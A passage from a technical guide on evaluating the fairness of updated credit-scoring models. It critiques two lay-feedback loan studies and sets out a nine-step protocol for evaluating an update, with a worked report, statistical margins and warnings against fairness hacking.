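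The significant excess keeps developers from sacrificing accuracy to correct a gap that may not exist, but it can make a model look fairer only because the test set is small. It also shouldn't replace a test of the change, because a group's score can fall from 3 to 0 when its interval moves slightly, without good evidence that the gap shrank.

Kearns and others weight groups by size, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for people who may need protection most. If the evaluator multiplies each gap by the group's share of the test set, a 70-point gap counts as 0.7 points for a group that makes up 1% of the set and 14 points for one that makes up 20%. A lender could improve its score by collecting less data on the groups it treats worst.

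The evaluator should therefore list the groups that are too small to test, with their sizes and the number of changed decisions, and not count them as passing. The evaluator can combine some of these groups if they decide how before seeing the results. The lender can also collect more cases or pool several periods. Pooling means adding up the people in each group across periods before calculating the gap, because averaging the absolute gaps from each period would keep the upward error. When only three decisions in a group have changed, someone can read the three files.

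## Two loan studies that measured feedback on many metrics

Taka and colleagues carried out a real version of the hypothetical running example. They retrained loan models on lay people's judgements and scored the results on up to seven fairness metrics, which gave as many as 17 fairness scores per model. They published the first of their two studies twice. *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reported it alone, and *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* later gave new figures for it and added the second study. They report no confidence intervals, repeated seeds or control retrain for either study, so readers must judge from other evidence which changes are likely to be real.

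### The first study

The researchers recruited 60 people with no background in AI through Prolific, an online research platform, and excluded two because of problems with their data. After a short tutorial, participants had 20 minutes to look through the model's decisions. They could see each applicant's details, the model's confidence, the weight of each feature and a graph of similar applicants. They couldn't see how their feedback would change the model, because the researchers retrained it only afterwards.

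The table shows results on 30,000 held-out applications for the models retrained on everyone's feedback with the three methods described earlier. It leaves out conditional demographic disparity (CDD), which has its own problems.

| Metric (better direction) | Attribute | Initial model | Labels | Unfair labels only | Labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher) | | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
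| Consistency (higher) | | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Theil index (lower) | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Demographic parity ratio, DPR (higher) | Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity difference, EOD (lower) | Gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| | Marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
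| | Age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Average odds difference, AOD (lower) | Gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | Marital status | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| | Age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Predictive parity difference, PPD (lower) | Gender | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | Marital status | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Age | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Before rounding, nine of the 12 group scores in the table improved under each method. DPR and EOD improved every time. Most changes were small. AOD for gender improved by 6% to 11%, which is only 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. The largest improvement, in EOD for marital status, was about 3.5 points.

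The nine improvements out of 12 should also count for less than nine separate improvements, because most of these metrics move together. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compared eight methods for reducing bias on seven credit datasets, including Home Credit. Across the resulting models, independence and separation had an average rank correlation of 0.95. A model that improves DPR will therefore usually improve EOD and AOD too. PPD, the only one of the four that measures sufficiency, got worse in seven of nine cases. This is expected when error rates become more equal and base rates differ.

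The table doesn't show whether the gaps narrowed because some people gained or because others lost, since that would take each group's own approval and error rates. With the standard benefit values described earlier, the accuracy and Theil index scores for "unfair labels only" imply that about nine in ten of the retrained model's additional errors were of the same kind. The model wrongly refused creditworthy applicants if the researchers coded approval as 1, or wrongly approved risky ones if they coded default as 1. The published scores fit both possibilities.

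### Two sets of results from the same feedback

The two versions of the paper used feedback from the same 58 people, and the initial model had the same DPR in both to two decimal places. The retrained models did not. Here are the percentage changes in DPR, where a positive number is an improvement:

| Method | Version | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Earlier | +0.1 | −3.6 | +0.2 |
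| | Later | +1.7 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Unfair labels only | Earlier | +1.6 | +5.5 | +0.2 |
| | Later | +1.6 | +4.3 | +2.3 |
| Labels and weights | Earlier | +0.1 | −3.9 | −5.8 |
| | Later | +1.7 | +2.0 | +1.0 |

Three of the nine changes reversed direction, and the average change went from a 0.6% deterioration to a 2.0% improvement. In the earlier version, Taka and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the three methods for any metric or attribute, but in the later version they found that DPR and EOD improved for every attribute under every method.

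Something in the retraining or scoring must have differed between the versions, and it had a larger effect than most of those the study set out to measure. A control retrain or a set of seeds would have revealed roughly this in advance.

The best-supported finding of the first study is that, in both versions, adding only the "unfair" cases improved DPR and AOD for all three attributes, worsened PPD for all three and reduced accuracy more than the other methods did. This doesn't show that the participants' choice of cases mattered. Testing that would require retraining the model with random flips.

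### The second study

For the second study, Taka and colleagues trained a new model on 10,000 applications and tested it on 1,000. The 66 participants could mark a decision as unfair, change the feature weights or do both. They could then see the new accuracy, DPR and AOD.

Afterwards the researchers pooled everyone's feedback, as before. They also added a counterfactual metric (CF), which is 1 minus the counterfactual flip rate. Its ideal value is 1, and a score of 0.88 means a flip rate of about 12%.

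| Metric (better direction) | Attribute | Initial model | Unfair labels only | Unfair labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher) | | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Consistency (higher) | | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| DPR (higher) | Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| | Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| | Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| AOD (lower) | Gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| | Marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
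| | Age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CF (higher) | Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| | Marital status | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | Age | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

AOD for gender, which had improved in the first study, got worse by 17% and 46% in the second. Taka and colleagues call this surprising but consider the changes slight, saying that DPR for gender stays above 0.8, which is true only of the model trained on labels alone. DPR fell to 0.78 in the model trained with weights.

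They consider the results for marital status more encouraging, reporting an average improvement of 2.77%. That figure averages only the five scores that improved. Including the sixth, which got worse, lowers the average to 1.8%.

The studies differed in several ways, so it is hard to say why their results disagree. The second study's initial model treated women and men more equally, which left less room for improvement. That model also had a seventh as much training data, so the feedback may have had more influence. The second study used different participants, who could see two of the metrics. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that seeing fairness metrics makes people's feedback worse. Much of the disagreement could also be noise, because the second study's test set was very small where it mattered most.

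### Eighty defaulters

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* reports an 8% default rate in the full Home Credit dataset. Taka and colleagues kept the original proportions when they drew the sample for their second study, so a test set of 1,000 contains about 80 people who defaulted. AOD weights the gap among those 80 and the gap among the other 920 equally.

If half of the 80 defaulters are women, changing one decision about a defaulter moves a group's false-positive rate by 2.5 points and AOD by 1.25 points. The smaller of the two reported deteriorations for gender, from 0.14 to 0.16, is about 2.3 points, so two such changes would be enough to produce it.

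The paired formula from the previous section gives a rough margin of error. The margin depends on how many decisions changed, which the researchers don't report, so the table shows it for two assumed values. The calculation also assumes equal numbers of women and men, and as many approvals gained as lost. All figures are in percentage points.

| | First study (30,000 test cases) | Second study (1,000 test cases) |
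|---|---|---|
| Defaulters at an 8% default rate | 2,400 | 80 |
| 95% margin if 5% of decisions changed | ±0.9 | ±5.1 |
| 95% margin if 15% of decisions changed | ±1.6 | ±8.9 |
| Reported changes in AOD for gender | −0.9, −1.5, −1.6 | +2.3, +6.4 |

If few decisions changed, the 6.4-point deterioration is probably real for that model, and so are most of the improvements in the first study. If 15% changed, as in the running example, all five changes could be due to chance. The first study's margins may be a little smaller than shown, because the researchers seem to have balanced the classes in that test set too, which would leave more defaulters in it. None of these margins includes the variation from retraining.

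The problem is worse for age, which involves more groups. If five age bands had 16 defaulters each, and a model approved 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in every band, its true AOD would be zero. But AOD compares the highest and lowest rates, which will differ by chance in groups this small. The model's measured AOD would average about 0.17, half of the 0.34 that Taka and colleagues report for their initial model. According to *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, only 4% of Home Credit applicants are under 25. That would be about 40 people in the test set, perhaps three of them defaulters.

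The low default rate also makes accuracy a poor guide in the second study. Approving everyone would have been 92% accurate, compared with 69.9% for the initial model. The researchers trained the model to put more emphasis on the rare defaulters, so its lower accuracy isn't a fault. But a drop of one or two points in accuracy is little help in judging whether the model got better or worse at finding defaulters.

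### How percentages mislead

The largest percentage changes in the first study were in CDD for age, which changed by −199%, +161% and +404% under the three methods. It started at 0.0004, so even the largest change was less than 0.002. In the earlier version, which had similarly large percentages, the researchers described a "vast improvement" in this metric.

CDD started at about −0.04 for gender and marital status, and a negative baseline makes even the direction of a percentage change unclear. Under the "labels" method, CDD for gender changed by +5.6%. If the researchers divided by −0.04, the score fell to −0.042, an improvement by their rule that lower is better. If they divided by 0.04, it rose to −0.038, a deterioration. Their table doesn't show which is right, because both values round to the −0.04 it reports.

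Percentage changes also make it hard to compare metrics that start at different levels. Under "unfair labels only", PPD for gender got worse by 59%, or about one percentage point, while EOD for marital status improved by 15%, or about three and a half percentage points.

Conversely, when a score is near its maximum, a percentage change can make an improvement look small. In the second study, the model trained on labels and weights raised CF for marital status by 1.8%, which means the flip rate fell from about 8% to 6% and roughly a fifth of the flips disappeared.

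Averages of percentages need checking too. Taka and colleagues report an average AOD improvement of 10.67% in the first study, but only one of the nine changes in their table is that large. The seven improvements average 6.1%, and all nine changes average 4.4%.

Reporting the old score, the new score and the difference between them avoids most of these problems and takes up hardly any more space.

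### How running averages mislead

For each personalized model in the first study, the researchers reported the running average over all the retraining steps instead of the final score.

Suppose a participant judges six applications and AOD falls steadily from 0.15 to 0.12, by 0.005 each time. The final model's AOD is 20% better than the initial model's, but the running average is 0.1325, an improvement of only 12%. With a longer steady trend, the running average would show little more than half of the true change.

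The running average can also get the direction of the change wrong. If the six models score 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.16, the running average shows a 9% improvement, but the final model, which a lender would deploy, is 7% worse than the initial one.

Averaging is a reasonable way to show the trend in noisy scores, but if one more judgement can change a metric enough that the graph needs smoothing, the evaluator should find out why. Training the model with several seeds at each step and averaging across the seeds would reduce the noise without mixing in scores from models that used less feedback.

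### Pooled and personalized models

In the first study, Taka and colleagues found smaller improvements in the personalized models than in the pooled ones. Part of that difference may be due to the calculation, because the personalized scores are running averages, while each pooled score comes from one final model.

It can't account for everything, because for age the two kinds of model moved in opposite directions. These are the percentage changes from the initial model:

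| Age metric | Feedback used | First study, pooled | First study, personalized | Second study, pooled | Second study, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (higher is better) | Unfair labels only | +2.3 | −1.7 | −7.5 | −6.9 |
| | Labels and weights | +1.0 | −2.7 | −22.9 | −5.6 |
| AOD (lower is better) | Unfair labels only | −1.8 | +1.8 | +13.3 | −5.1 |
| | Labels and weights | +0.1 | +2.9 | +23.8 | −6.8 |

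With unfair labels only, pooling the feedback improved AOD in the first study and made it worse in the second, while the personalized models did the reverse. The second study's personalized models also improved AOD for age but made DPR worse.

The researchers write in the later version that age fairness improved slightly in two sets of personalized models from the first study. This contradicts their table, where DPR, EOD and AOD for age, averaged over participants, all got worse under all three methods. AOD for gender improved for almost every participant.

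A pooled model need not behave like the average of the personalized ones. If ten people each object to the same rejection, each personalized model is trained on one extra case, while the pooled model is trained on ten copies of it. If they each object to a different rejection, the pooled model is trained on one copy of each case. An organisation that plans to deploy one model therefore has to test that model, because it can't infer its fairness from the separate effects of each person's feedback.

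About a quarter of the participants in Taka and colleagues' study made DPR for gender worse when only their "unfair" labels were used. But no one's feedback moved that ratio by much more than 1% (less than 0.01 on a baseline of 0.76), so it is doubtful that these people really differed from the rest. The researchers found no link between participants' own age, gender or ethnicity and the fairness of their models, though with 58 people they could have missed a moderate one.

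### What participants meant by "fair"

Before the second study's main task, participants answered a question about how they would judge fairness in lending:

| Idea of fairness | Participants (of 66) | How the researchers classified it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people the same whether or not the law protects them | 31 | Counterfactual fairness |
| Don't put legally protected groups at a disproportionate disadvantage | 25 | Group fairness |
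| Treat similar people in the same way | 9 | Individual fairness |

The screen showed DPR and AOD, both group metrics, so almost half the participants saw no information about the idea of fairness they had chosen. Taka and colleagues recognise this mismatch and recommend letting people choose from a range of metrics.

The classification is also debatable. Someone who wants everyone treated the same might mean that changing an applicant's gender shouldn't change the decision. They might also mean that protected groups shouldn't get special help, which is closer to objecting to some group metrics than to endorsing the counterfactual metric.

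If we accept the classification, the feedback did little to advance the most popular idea. The initial model's flip rate for gender was about 12%, meaning that about one applicant in eight would have received a different decision if their recorded gender had been different. Taka and colleagues call this a good score. After retraining, the rate was 11% or 12%. Removing gender from the model's 49 features would have reduced it to zero without any feedback.

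The participants' choice of features suggests that many had a goal other than making the model ignore protected attributes. In the first study, 39 of the 58 participants changed the weight of car ownership, more than for any other feature, and cut it by an average of 63%. Only 28 changed the weight of gender, 23 that of age and 22 that of marital status. On average, they lowered the weight of gender by 73% but raised that of age by 63% and that of marital status by 134%. A few large increases from a low starting weight could produce the averages for age and marital status, but the results still don't suggest a shared wish to make the model ignore protected attributes.

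In the second study, 44 of the 66 participants changed the weight on age, 39 on income and 33 on years in the current job. Twenty-eight changed the weight on car ownership, this time raising it by an average of 5%.

Taka and colleagues think that many participants were judging whether the applicant could afford the repayments, which none of the metrics in either study measures. In the earlier version, they suggest that the improvements in group fairness may have been "happy accidents" while people were trying to fix other problems. If so, there is little reason to expect the same improvements from other participants.

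### The researchers' case for feedback

Taka and colleagues conclude that marking decisions as unfair and adjusting weights is a good way for people without technical training to express their views, and that this feedback can improve fairness metrics, especially AOD and CF. They think it could be used before deployment, when labelling training data, and when checking models already in use. Because pooled feedback led to improvements in the first study, they also think a crowd might be wiser than its individual members.

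The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small, that they didn't divide participants by expertise, and that they showed everyone the applications in the same order. They had to rescale the feature weights after every change because the weights no longer added up to 1. They chose the age bands themselves and suggest that users could help choose them. Participants in the second study rated the task as mentally demanding, and the researchers recommend giving people at least an hour instead of 20 minutes. Both studies used loan data, and the researchers considered the models reasonably fair to begin with.

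Their strongest argument is that standard metrics may be the wrong test. If participants care about affordability or the relevance of owning a car, a model could come closer to their views while AOD stays the same or gets worse. That is a good reason to collect feedback, but it also means that a better AOD isn't evidence that the model now reflects those views. To test that, the researchers would have needed to ask other people to judge the new decisions.

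The evidence on the metrics is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the second study, the pooled feedback made AOD worse in four of six cases, and CF never changed by more than about 0.02. The claim that feedback "can" improve these metrics is true, but random changes to the training data can also improve them.

### Earlier and later experiments

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, ran the experiment that Taka and colleagues built on. Nakao's team analysed the responses of 388 people to 300 decisions by a logistic regression model, which the team had trained on a financial company's past loan decisions. The model approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate of citizens. The company itself had approved them at 0.854 times the rate of citizens, so training had widened the gap.

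Of the 388 participants, 230 suggested new feature weights. Combining all their suggestions raised the ratio to 0.814, just above the researchers' 0.8 cut-off for discrimination. This result covers only one metric and one attribute, although it looks like a clearer success than either of the later studies.

The way the researchers combined the suggestions also limits what the result means. They averaged the weights that participants had suggested for each application and used those averages to decide that application again, keeping the original weights where nobody had suggested a change. They then calculated the ratio for the same 300 applications. The result shows that people's corrections would have narrowed the gap among the applicants they looked at, but not that a model could learn from those corrections to treat new applicants more equally.

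When the researchers applied each person's average weights separately, 115 people raised the ratio and 115 lowered it, as one would expect if the suggestions had nothing to do with nationality. But the improvements were larger than the declines, with an average ratio of 0.91 among those who raised it and 0.63 among those who lowered it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality. They differed in how they treated credit risk, joint mortgages and the type of loan, so the effect on foreigners was indirect.

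Participants in this study also marked decisions as unfair, and about two-thirds of those marks concerned approvals. Objections to loans for citizens made up 58% of all the marks, while objections to refusing foreigners made up only 14%. If a developer flipped the labels of these cases and retrained the model, most of the added cases would be refusals of citizens. The gap between the two groups could then narrow because the model approves fewer citizens.

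Nakao and colleagues hope for ways to guard against bad feedback, and Taka and colleagues consider leaving out participants whose feedback makes fairness worse, although they recognise that this depends on the choice of metric. Such filtering can also mislead, because even if everyone's feedback moved a metric at random, discarding the people who made it worse would leave only people who had made it better. An evaluator who wants to filter feedback should choose whom to exclude using one set of applications and measure the result on another. Excluding people for disagreeing with a metric also undermines the reason for asking them.

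*FAIRPLAI* (2025) shows stakeholders how accuracy, privacy and outcomes for different groups trade off, and lets them choose the fairness criterion and the balance they prefer. On benchmark datasets, this approach produced smaller disparities than automated methods while keeping strong privacy protections. People who choose a model partly for its small disparities will tend to get them, so the result mainly shows that stakeholders can steer a model towards a goal they have chosen. Participants in the loan studies had a harder task because they had to influence the model one application at a time.

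## A protocol for evaluating and reporting an update

Taka and colleagues published two sets of results based on feedback from the same participants. The results differ, and readers can't tell which choices in the retraining or scoring caused the difference. An evaluator can prevent this problem by writing down every choice before scoring the updated model, and by reporting what other reasonable choices would have given.

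### How much evaluation choices can change a score

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how far an evaluator can move a fairness score without touching the model. They used US census data to predict who has public health insurance, and trained 61,440 models, each with a different combination of design decisions. Their metric was the equalized odds difference, the larger of the gaps in true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) between racial groups. It runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. They then scored each model in 28 ways by combining three decisions:

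| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to group people by race | Compare the majority with everyone else, or compare every group separately |
| What to do with groups left out of the training data | Keep them in the test data, or leave them out there too |
| Which test records to use | All of them, one of two selected regions, Los Angeles only, San Francisco only, non-military people only, or citizens only |

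For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8%, the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 under the researchers' standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

For example, suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in the majority group, 90% in one minority group and 60% in another, and the two minority groups have the same number of creditworthy applicants. The largest gap is 30 points. If the evaluator merges the two minority groups, their combined rate is 75% and the gap falls to five points. If the evaluator keeps the groups separate but leaves out the one with the 60% rate, the gap is ten points.

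The 94.51% figure probably overstates the problem for a careful audit. The metric takes the largest gap between any two groups, and the two smallest racial groups together made up 0.33% of the training records. Rates in groups this small can easily be 0% or 100%, which produces scores near 1. Setting a minimum group size would remove many of these extreme scores, but an evaluator who sets it after seeing the scores has as much freedom to influence the result as before.

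### Fairness hacking and multiverse analysis

Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for changing the evaluation until a discriminating model looks fair. Other researchers had earlier used the term for calculating many metrics and reporting only the best results. Both practices resemble p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, a 2024 paper, describes a related problem, D-hacking, which can arise when developers are allowed to report fairness improvements on the training data. Developers can manipulate these improvements, which may not hold for new people.

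In a multiverse analysis, the evaluator lists the defensible options for each decision, scores the model under every combination and publishes all the scores. For an update, the evaluator should calculate the change from the frozen model to the updated one under each combination. A lender might try three sets of age bands, include or exclude groups of fewer than 30 people, use the intended or matched thresholds, and use the recorded outcomes or a panel's labels. These options give 24 estimates of the same change. If the gap between groups shrinks in 23 of them, the direction of the change hardly depends on the choices. If it shrinks in only 13, the evaluator should find out which decision reverses the result and report it.

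A dishonest evaluator could use the same grid to find the most flattering combination, so the plan has to name one combination as the main analysis. Simson and colleagues warn against searching the results for the best score and recommend publishing every result. Someone could also pad the grid with favourable options, which is a reason to let a critic of the model add options too.

Scoring a fixed model in 24 ways takes little computing, but varying its design takes far more because each combination of choices needs its own training run. In the insurance study, the method of splitting the data into training and test sets accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness score, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31%. Few developers would think of the split as a fairness decision. It determines which members of the smallest groups end up in the test set, which may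 explain part of its effect. A random 1% of the models, about 600, was enough to identify the most influential decisions but not to rank the minor ones.

The study examined scores for single models, so it doesn't show how often evaluation choices reverse the direction of a change. Some errors will cancel when both models go through the same evaluation, but others won't. In Ceross and Zhu's census example, weighting the records turned a smaller gap into a larger one. In Zhang and Chu's audits, survey weights changed 4 of 96 verdicts on census data. The Python package Multiversum, cited in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), helps evaluators run analyses of how evaluation choices affect scores.

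### Nine steps

The protocol below has nine steps, each with something to keep on file and a warning sign to look for.

| Step | Output | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the harms and primary metrics | A dated plan with metrics, margins, groups and a decision rule | No plausible result would stop the update |
| 2. Freeze the data and code | Saved copies of the frozen model, test records and scoring code | The frozen model no longer reproduces its own decisions |
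| 3. Train the arms | Updated models and control retrains, with seeds and logs | The arms differ in something besides the feedback |
| 4. Compute the battery | A file with each applicant's decisions, true label and groups, and a score for every metric | A model that approves everyone gets a demographic parity ratio (DPR) below 1 |
| 5. Estimate the changes | A change and an interval for each metric | The calculation treats the two models' results as separate samples |
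| 6. Give verdicts | Reduction, increase, within the margin or inconclusive | The margin differs from the one in the plan |
| 7. Show all results | A table of every planned metric | The table has fewer rows than the plan |
| 8. Decide | A signed decision with reasons | The decision breaks the planned rule without an explanation |
| 9. Set the next audit | A date, a list of events that would bring it forward, and a person responsible | The only trigger is a drop in overall accuracy |

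#### Before anyone sees a score

The plan should specify the metrics and every option in the multiverse grid. Zhang and Chu want the auditor to declare both, because an organisation that sets its own test could search for a setup under which its model passes. A lender that audits itself can get some of the same protection by giving the plan to someone outside the development team before training starts.

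Saved code may not reproduce the same results if part of it is random. Narla fixed the seed for every model but still got different fairness results from identical runs, because Fairlearn's threshold-setting tool draws its own random numbers when it makes predictions. Setting that seed too, in all 22 places where the code used the tool, solved the problem. Running the full evaluation of the frozen model twice is an easy way to find such faults.

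Training needs several seeds for the same reason. When Zhang and Chu retrained a neural network with a new seed, 6 of its 60 fairness verdicts changed.

The evaluator should test the scoring code before seeing any real scores. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a model that predicts perfectly should get an equal opportunity difference (EOD) of 0 and a DPR of 0.71. If the code gives different values, it may have reversed the labels or used another formula.

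#### What the test could have found

Readers of an inconclusive result need to know the smallest change the test could have detected. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited simulated hospital models for 16 diseases and reported the smallest detectable gap for each attribute. The equalized-odds gap by age averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest detectable gap was 0.33, so the lack of significance was not evidence that the models treated age groups equally.

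The calculation is a rough guide because it uses only the smallest group. Gaps between richer and poorer areas averaged 0.54, below the supposed minimum of 0.67, and were still significant for all 16 diseases.

In the running example, the change in the TPR gap has a standard error of 3.5 points. The lender therefore has about an 80% chance of detecting a true change of ten points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. For the lender to have the same 80% chance of concluding that the gap shrank by more than a five-point margin, the true reduction would have to be about 15 points.

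Checks can also miss a problem without any warning. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic that looks for features through which a model disadvantages a group. They ran it on 48 cases with a known problem of this kind, but gave it unrelated features to examine. It identified the problem in none of the cases and returned "no material disparity" in 36. A report of a clean result should therefore state what the check examined.

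#### When to look again

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for the next audit. The plan should also list events that bring the audit forward, such as retraining, a new threshold, a new supplier of credit scores or a marked change in who applies.

Some lenders may also want an automatic alarm. Narla used simulated data to test an alarm that adds up how far the gap in approval rates exceeds 0.11 at each check, and alerts someone when the total passes 0.1. With monthly checks, a gap of 0.15 would add 0.04 each time and set off the alarm in the third month. Lenders can measure approval rates immediately, but they can't calculate EOD until they know who repaid.

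Alarm settings may not transfer from one population to another. Roy and colleagues tested an alarm that, at the middle of three settings, caught 40 of 48 simulated deteriorations and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three simulated populations, and seven of the eight misses came from another. A lender that tunes an alarm on its urban branches could get too many or too few alerts from its rural ones.

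### How existing proposals compare

Three proposals from 2026 cover parts of this protocol. Ceross and Zhu want every report on an updated model to document five things:

- the target, meaning which models, population and period the comparison covers
- the audit data, including how the auditor obtained the labels and how many people in each group gained or lost a positive decision
- the uncertainty, with an interval and a justification for the method behind it
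- the decision, with a margin set in advance and room for an inconclusive result
- the outcomes for each group under both models

Zhang and Chu wrote their protocol for a single model that may run on different hardware or software. The auditor declares which setups are acceptable, checks each one's settings and scores the records twice under each. The auditor then reports how many decisions changed, the range of every statistic, and whether each verdict depends on the setup. If a verdict does, the auditor audits the setup that the organisation will really use or narrows the list of acceptable setups.

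Roy and colleagues address the problem of having many metrics by formally testing only one, the equalized odds difference. They corrected that test for the number of diseases and attributes, and reported calibration and ranking quality for each group without formally testing either.

| | Ceross and Zhu | Zhang and Chu | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Updated and frozen models | One model under several setups | Groups within one model |
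| Fixed in advance | The margin | Setups, groups, weights and tests | One metric for formal testing |
| Treatment of doubtful results | Inconclusive | Dependent on the setup, or unsettled by sampling | Reported with the smallest detectable gap |

All three distinguish failing to find a gap from having evidence that there is none, but they differ on how much to test formally. Ceross and Zhu assess TPR and FPR separately and warn that the two intervals give no joint guarantee. A single formal test largely avoids that problem. For a loan update, a reasonable compromise is to test the two primary metrics suggested earlier, EOD and the predictive parity difference (PPD), and report the rest without formal tests.

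None of the proposals asks for a control retrain, so none can show what the feedback added. Each also has little evidence behind it. Ceross and Zhu say nobody has tried their checklist in a real deployment, Zhang and Chu concede that their records are incomplete by their own standard, and Roy and colleagues used only synthetic data.

Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics for clinical prediction models but rarely use them. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 metrics in 42 publications. Only two measured individual fairness, and only one measured usefulness for clinical decisions. The review also found gaps in how the literature addresses uncertainty, combined groups and real-world use. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined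 45 prominent papers on heart disease and COVID-19 models and found that none evaluated a fairness metric.

Matos and colleagues also think researchers rely too much on metrics that depend on a threshold, because the right threshold can vary between clinics. This objection is weaker for a lender with one fixed threshold, since applicants see only the decision, not the score. A lender that uses the score to set interest rates should also check calibration for each group.

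### A one-page report for the running example

The lender's report could look like this, assuming the plan named EOD and PPD as the primary metrics, with a margin of five percentage points.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the updated model replace the frozen one? |
| Test set | 1,000 applicants scored by both models: 600 in group A (420 repayers) and 400 in group B (200 repayers) |
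| Rule | Deploy only if the data show that EOD fell by more than five points and that PPD rose by no more than five |
| Changed decisions | 87 people gained approval, of whom 42 would default. 67 lost it, of whom 46 would have repaid |
| Effect of the feedback | Unknown, because there was no control retrain |
| Decision | Keep the frozen model |
| Next audit | Before any new version goes live, or in six months |

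| Metric | Frozen | Updated | Change | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOD (primary) | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.22 to −0.08 | Reduction: target met |
| PPD (primary) | 0.07 | 0.17 | +0.09 | +0.04 to +0.15 | Inconclusive: not shown to be within the limit |
| DPR | 0.59 | 0.83 | +0.25 | +0.17 to +0.32 | Improvement, but no margin set |
| Average odds difference (AOD) | 0.20 | 0.025 | −0.175 | Not calculated | None |
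| Conditional demographic disparity, by income | 0 | Not calculated | | | None |
| Theil index | 0.217 | 0.223 | +0.006 | Not calculated | None |
| Consistency | Not calculated | Not calculated | | | None |
| Counterfactual flip rate | Not calculated | Not calculated | | | None |
| Accuracy | 72.4% | 70.2% | −2.2 points | −4.6 to +0.2 | Within the margin |

The last table gives each group's own rates, with 95% intervals for the changes in percentage points.

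| Rate | A, frozen | A, updated | Change in A | B, frozen | B, updated | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 68% | 63% | −5.0 (−7.7 to −2.3) | 40% | 52.5% | +12.5 (+8.2 to +16.8) |
| TPR | 80% | 75% | −5.0 (−8.3 to −1.7) | 60% | 70% | +10.0 (+4.0 to +16.0) |
| FPR | 40% | 35% | −5.0 (−9.9 to −0.1) | 20% | 35% | +15.0 (+9.0 to +21.0) |
| Precision | 82.4% | 83.3% | +1.0 (−1.0 to +3.0) | 75.0% | 66.7% | −8.3 (−13.4 to −3.3) |

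The intervals for EOD and PPD use the signed gap, A minus B. AOD has no interval because the updated model's gap in FPR is zero in this test set, and the usual method is unreliable when a gap is zero. The rows marked "not calculated" should stay in the report. Without Consistency and the flip rate, the lender can't claim that the update treats similar people more alike.

Nearly all the increase in PPD comes from group B, where the updated model approved 36 defaulters whom the frozen model had refused. More data would probably not help this update pass, because if the PPD estimate stayed the same, about 1,600 applicants would be enough to show that the increase exceeds the limit. The lender would learn more by reading those 36 files and looking for a training change that keeps the additional loans to group B's repayers.

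### One composite score or the full table

A board may ask for a single number instead of three tables. The evaluator could average EOD, AOD, PPD and 1 − DPR, so that lower is better for all four. This composite falls by more than half, from 0.22 for the frozen model to 0.10 for the updated model, even though PPD more than doubles. PPD would need about 67% of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other three metrics, before the composite got worse.

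A composite score requires the lender to choose a weight for each metric. If the lender sets the weights in advance, nobody can pick out a favourable result afterwards. A composite also makes it easier to narrow down hundreds of candidate models during development.

However, a composite score lets an improvement in one metric offset any amount of harm in another without showing it. In the simulated hospital data, Roy and colleagues adjusted each group's predicted risks to match its outcomes more closely. This improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs, but it narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 and widened it in 28. Adjusting the thresholds after this step narrowed the gap in all 48. They argue that a single score would have hidden the difference between the calibration and error-rate results.

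The full table is better for deciding on an update if the primary metrics come first and the rest follow the order in the plan. If the board wants a one-word answer, the evaluator can apply the decision rule and report "pass" or "fail". Unlike an average, the rule limits PPD regardless of improvements in other metrics.

### When an old audit can carry over

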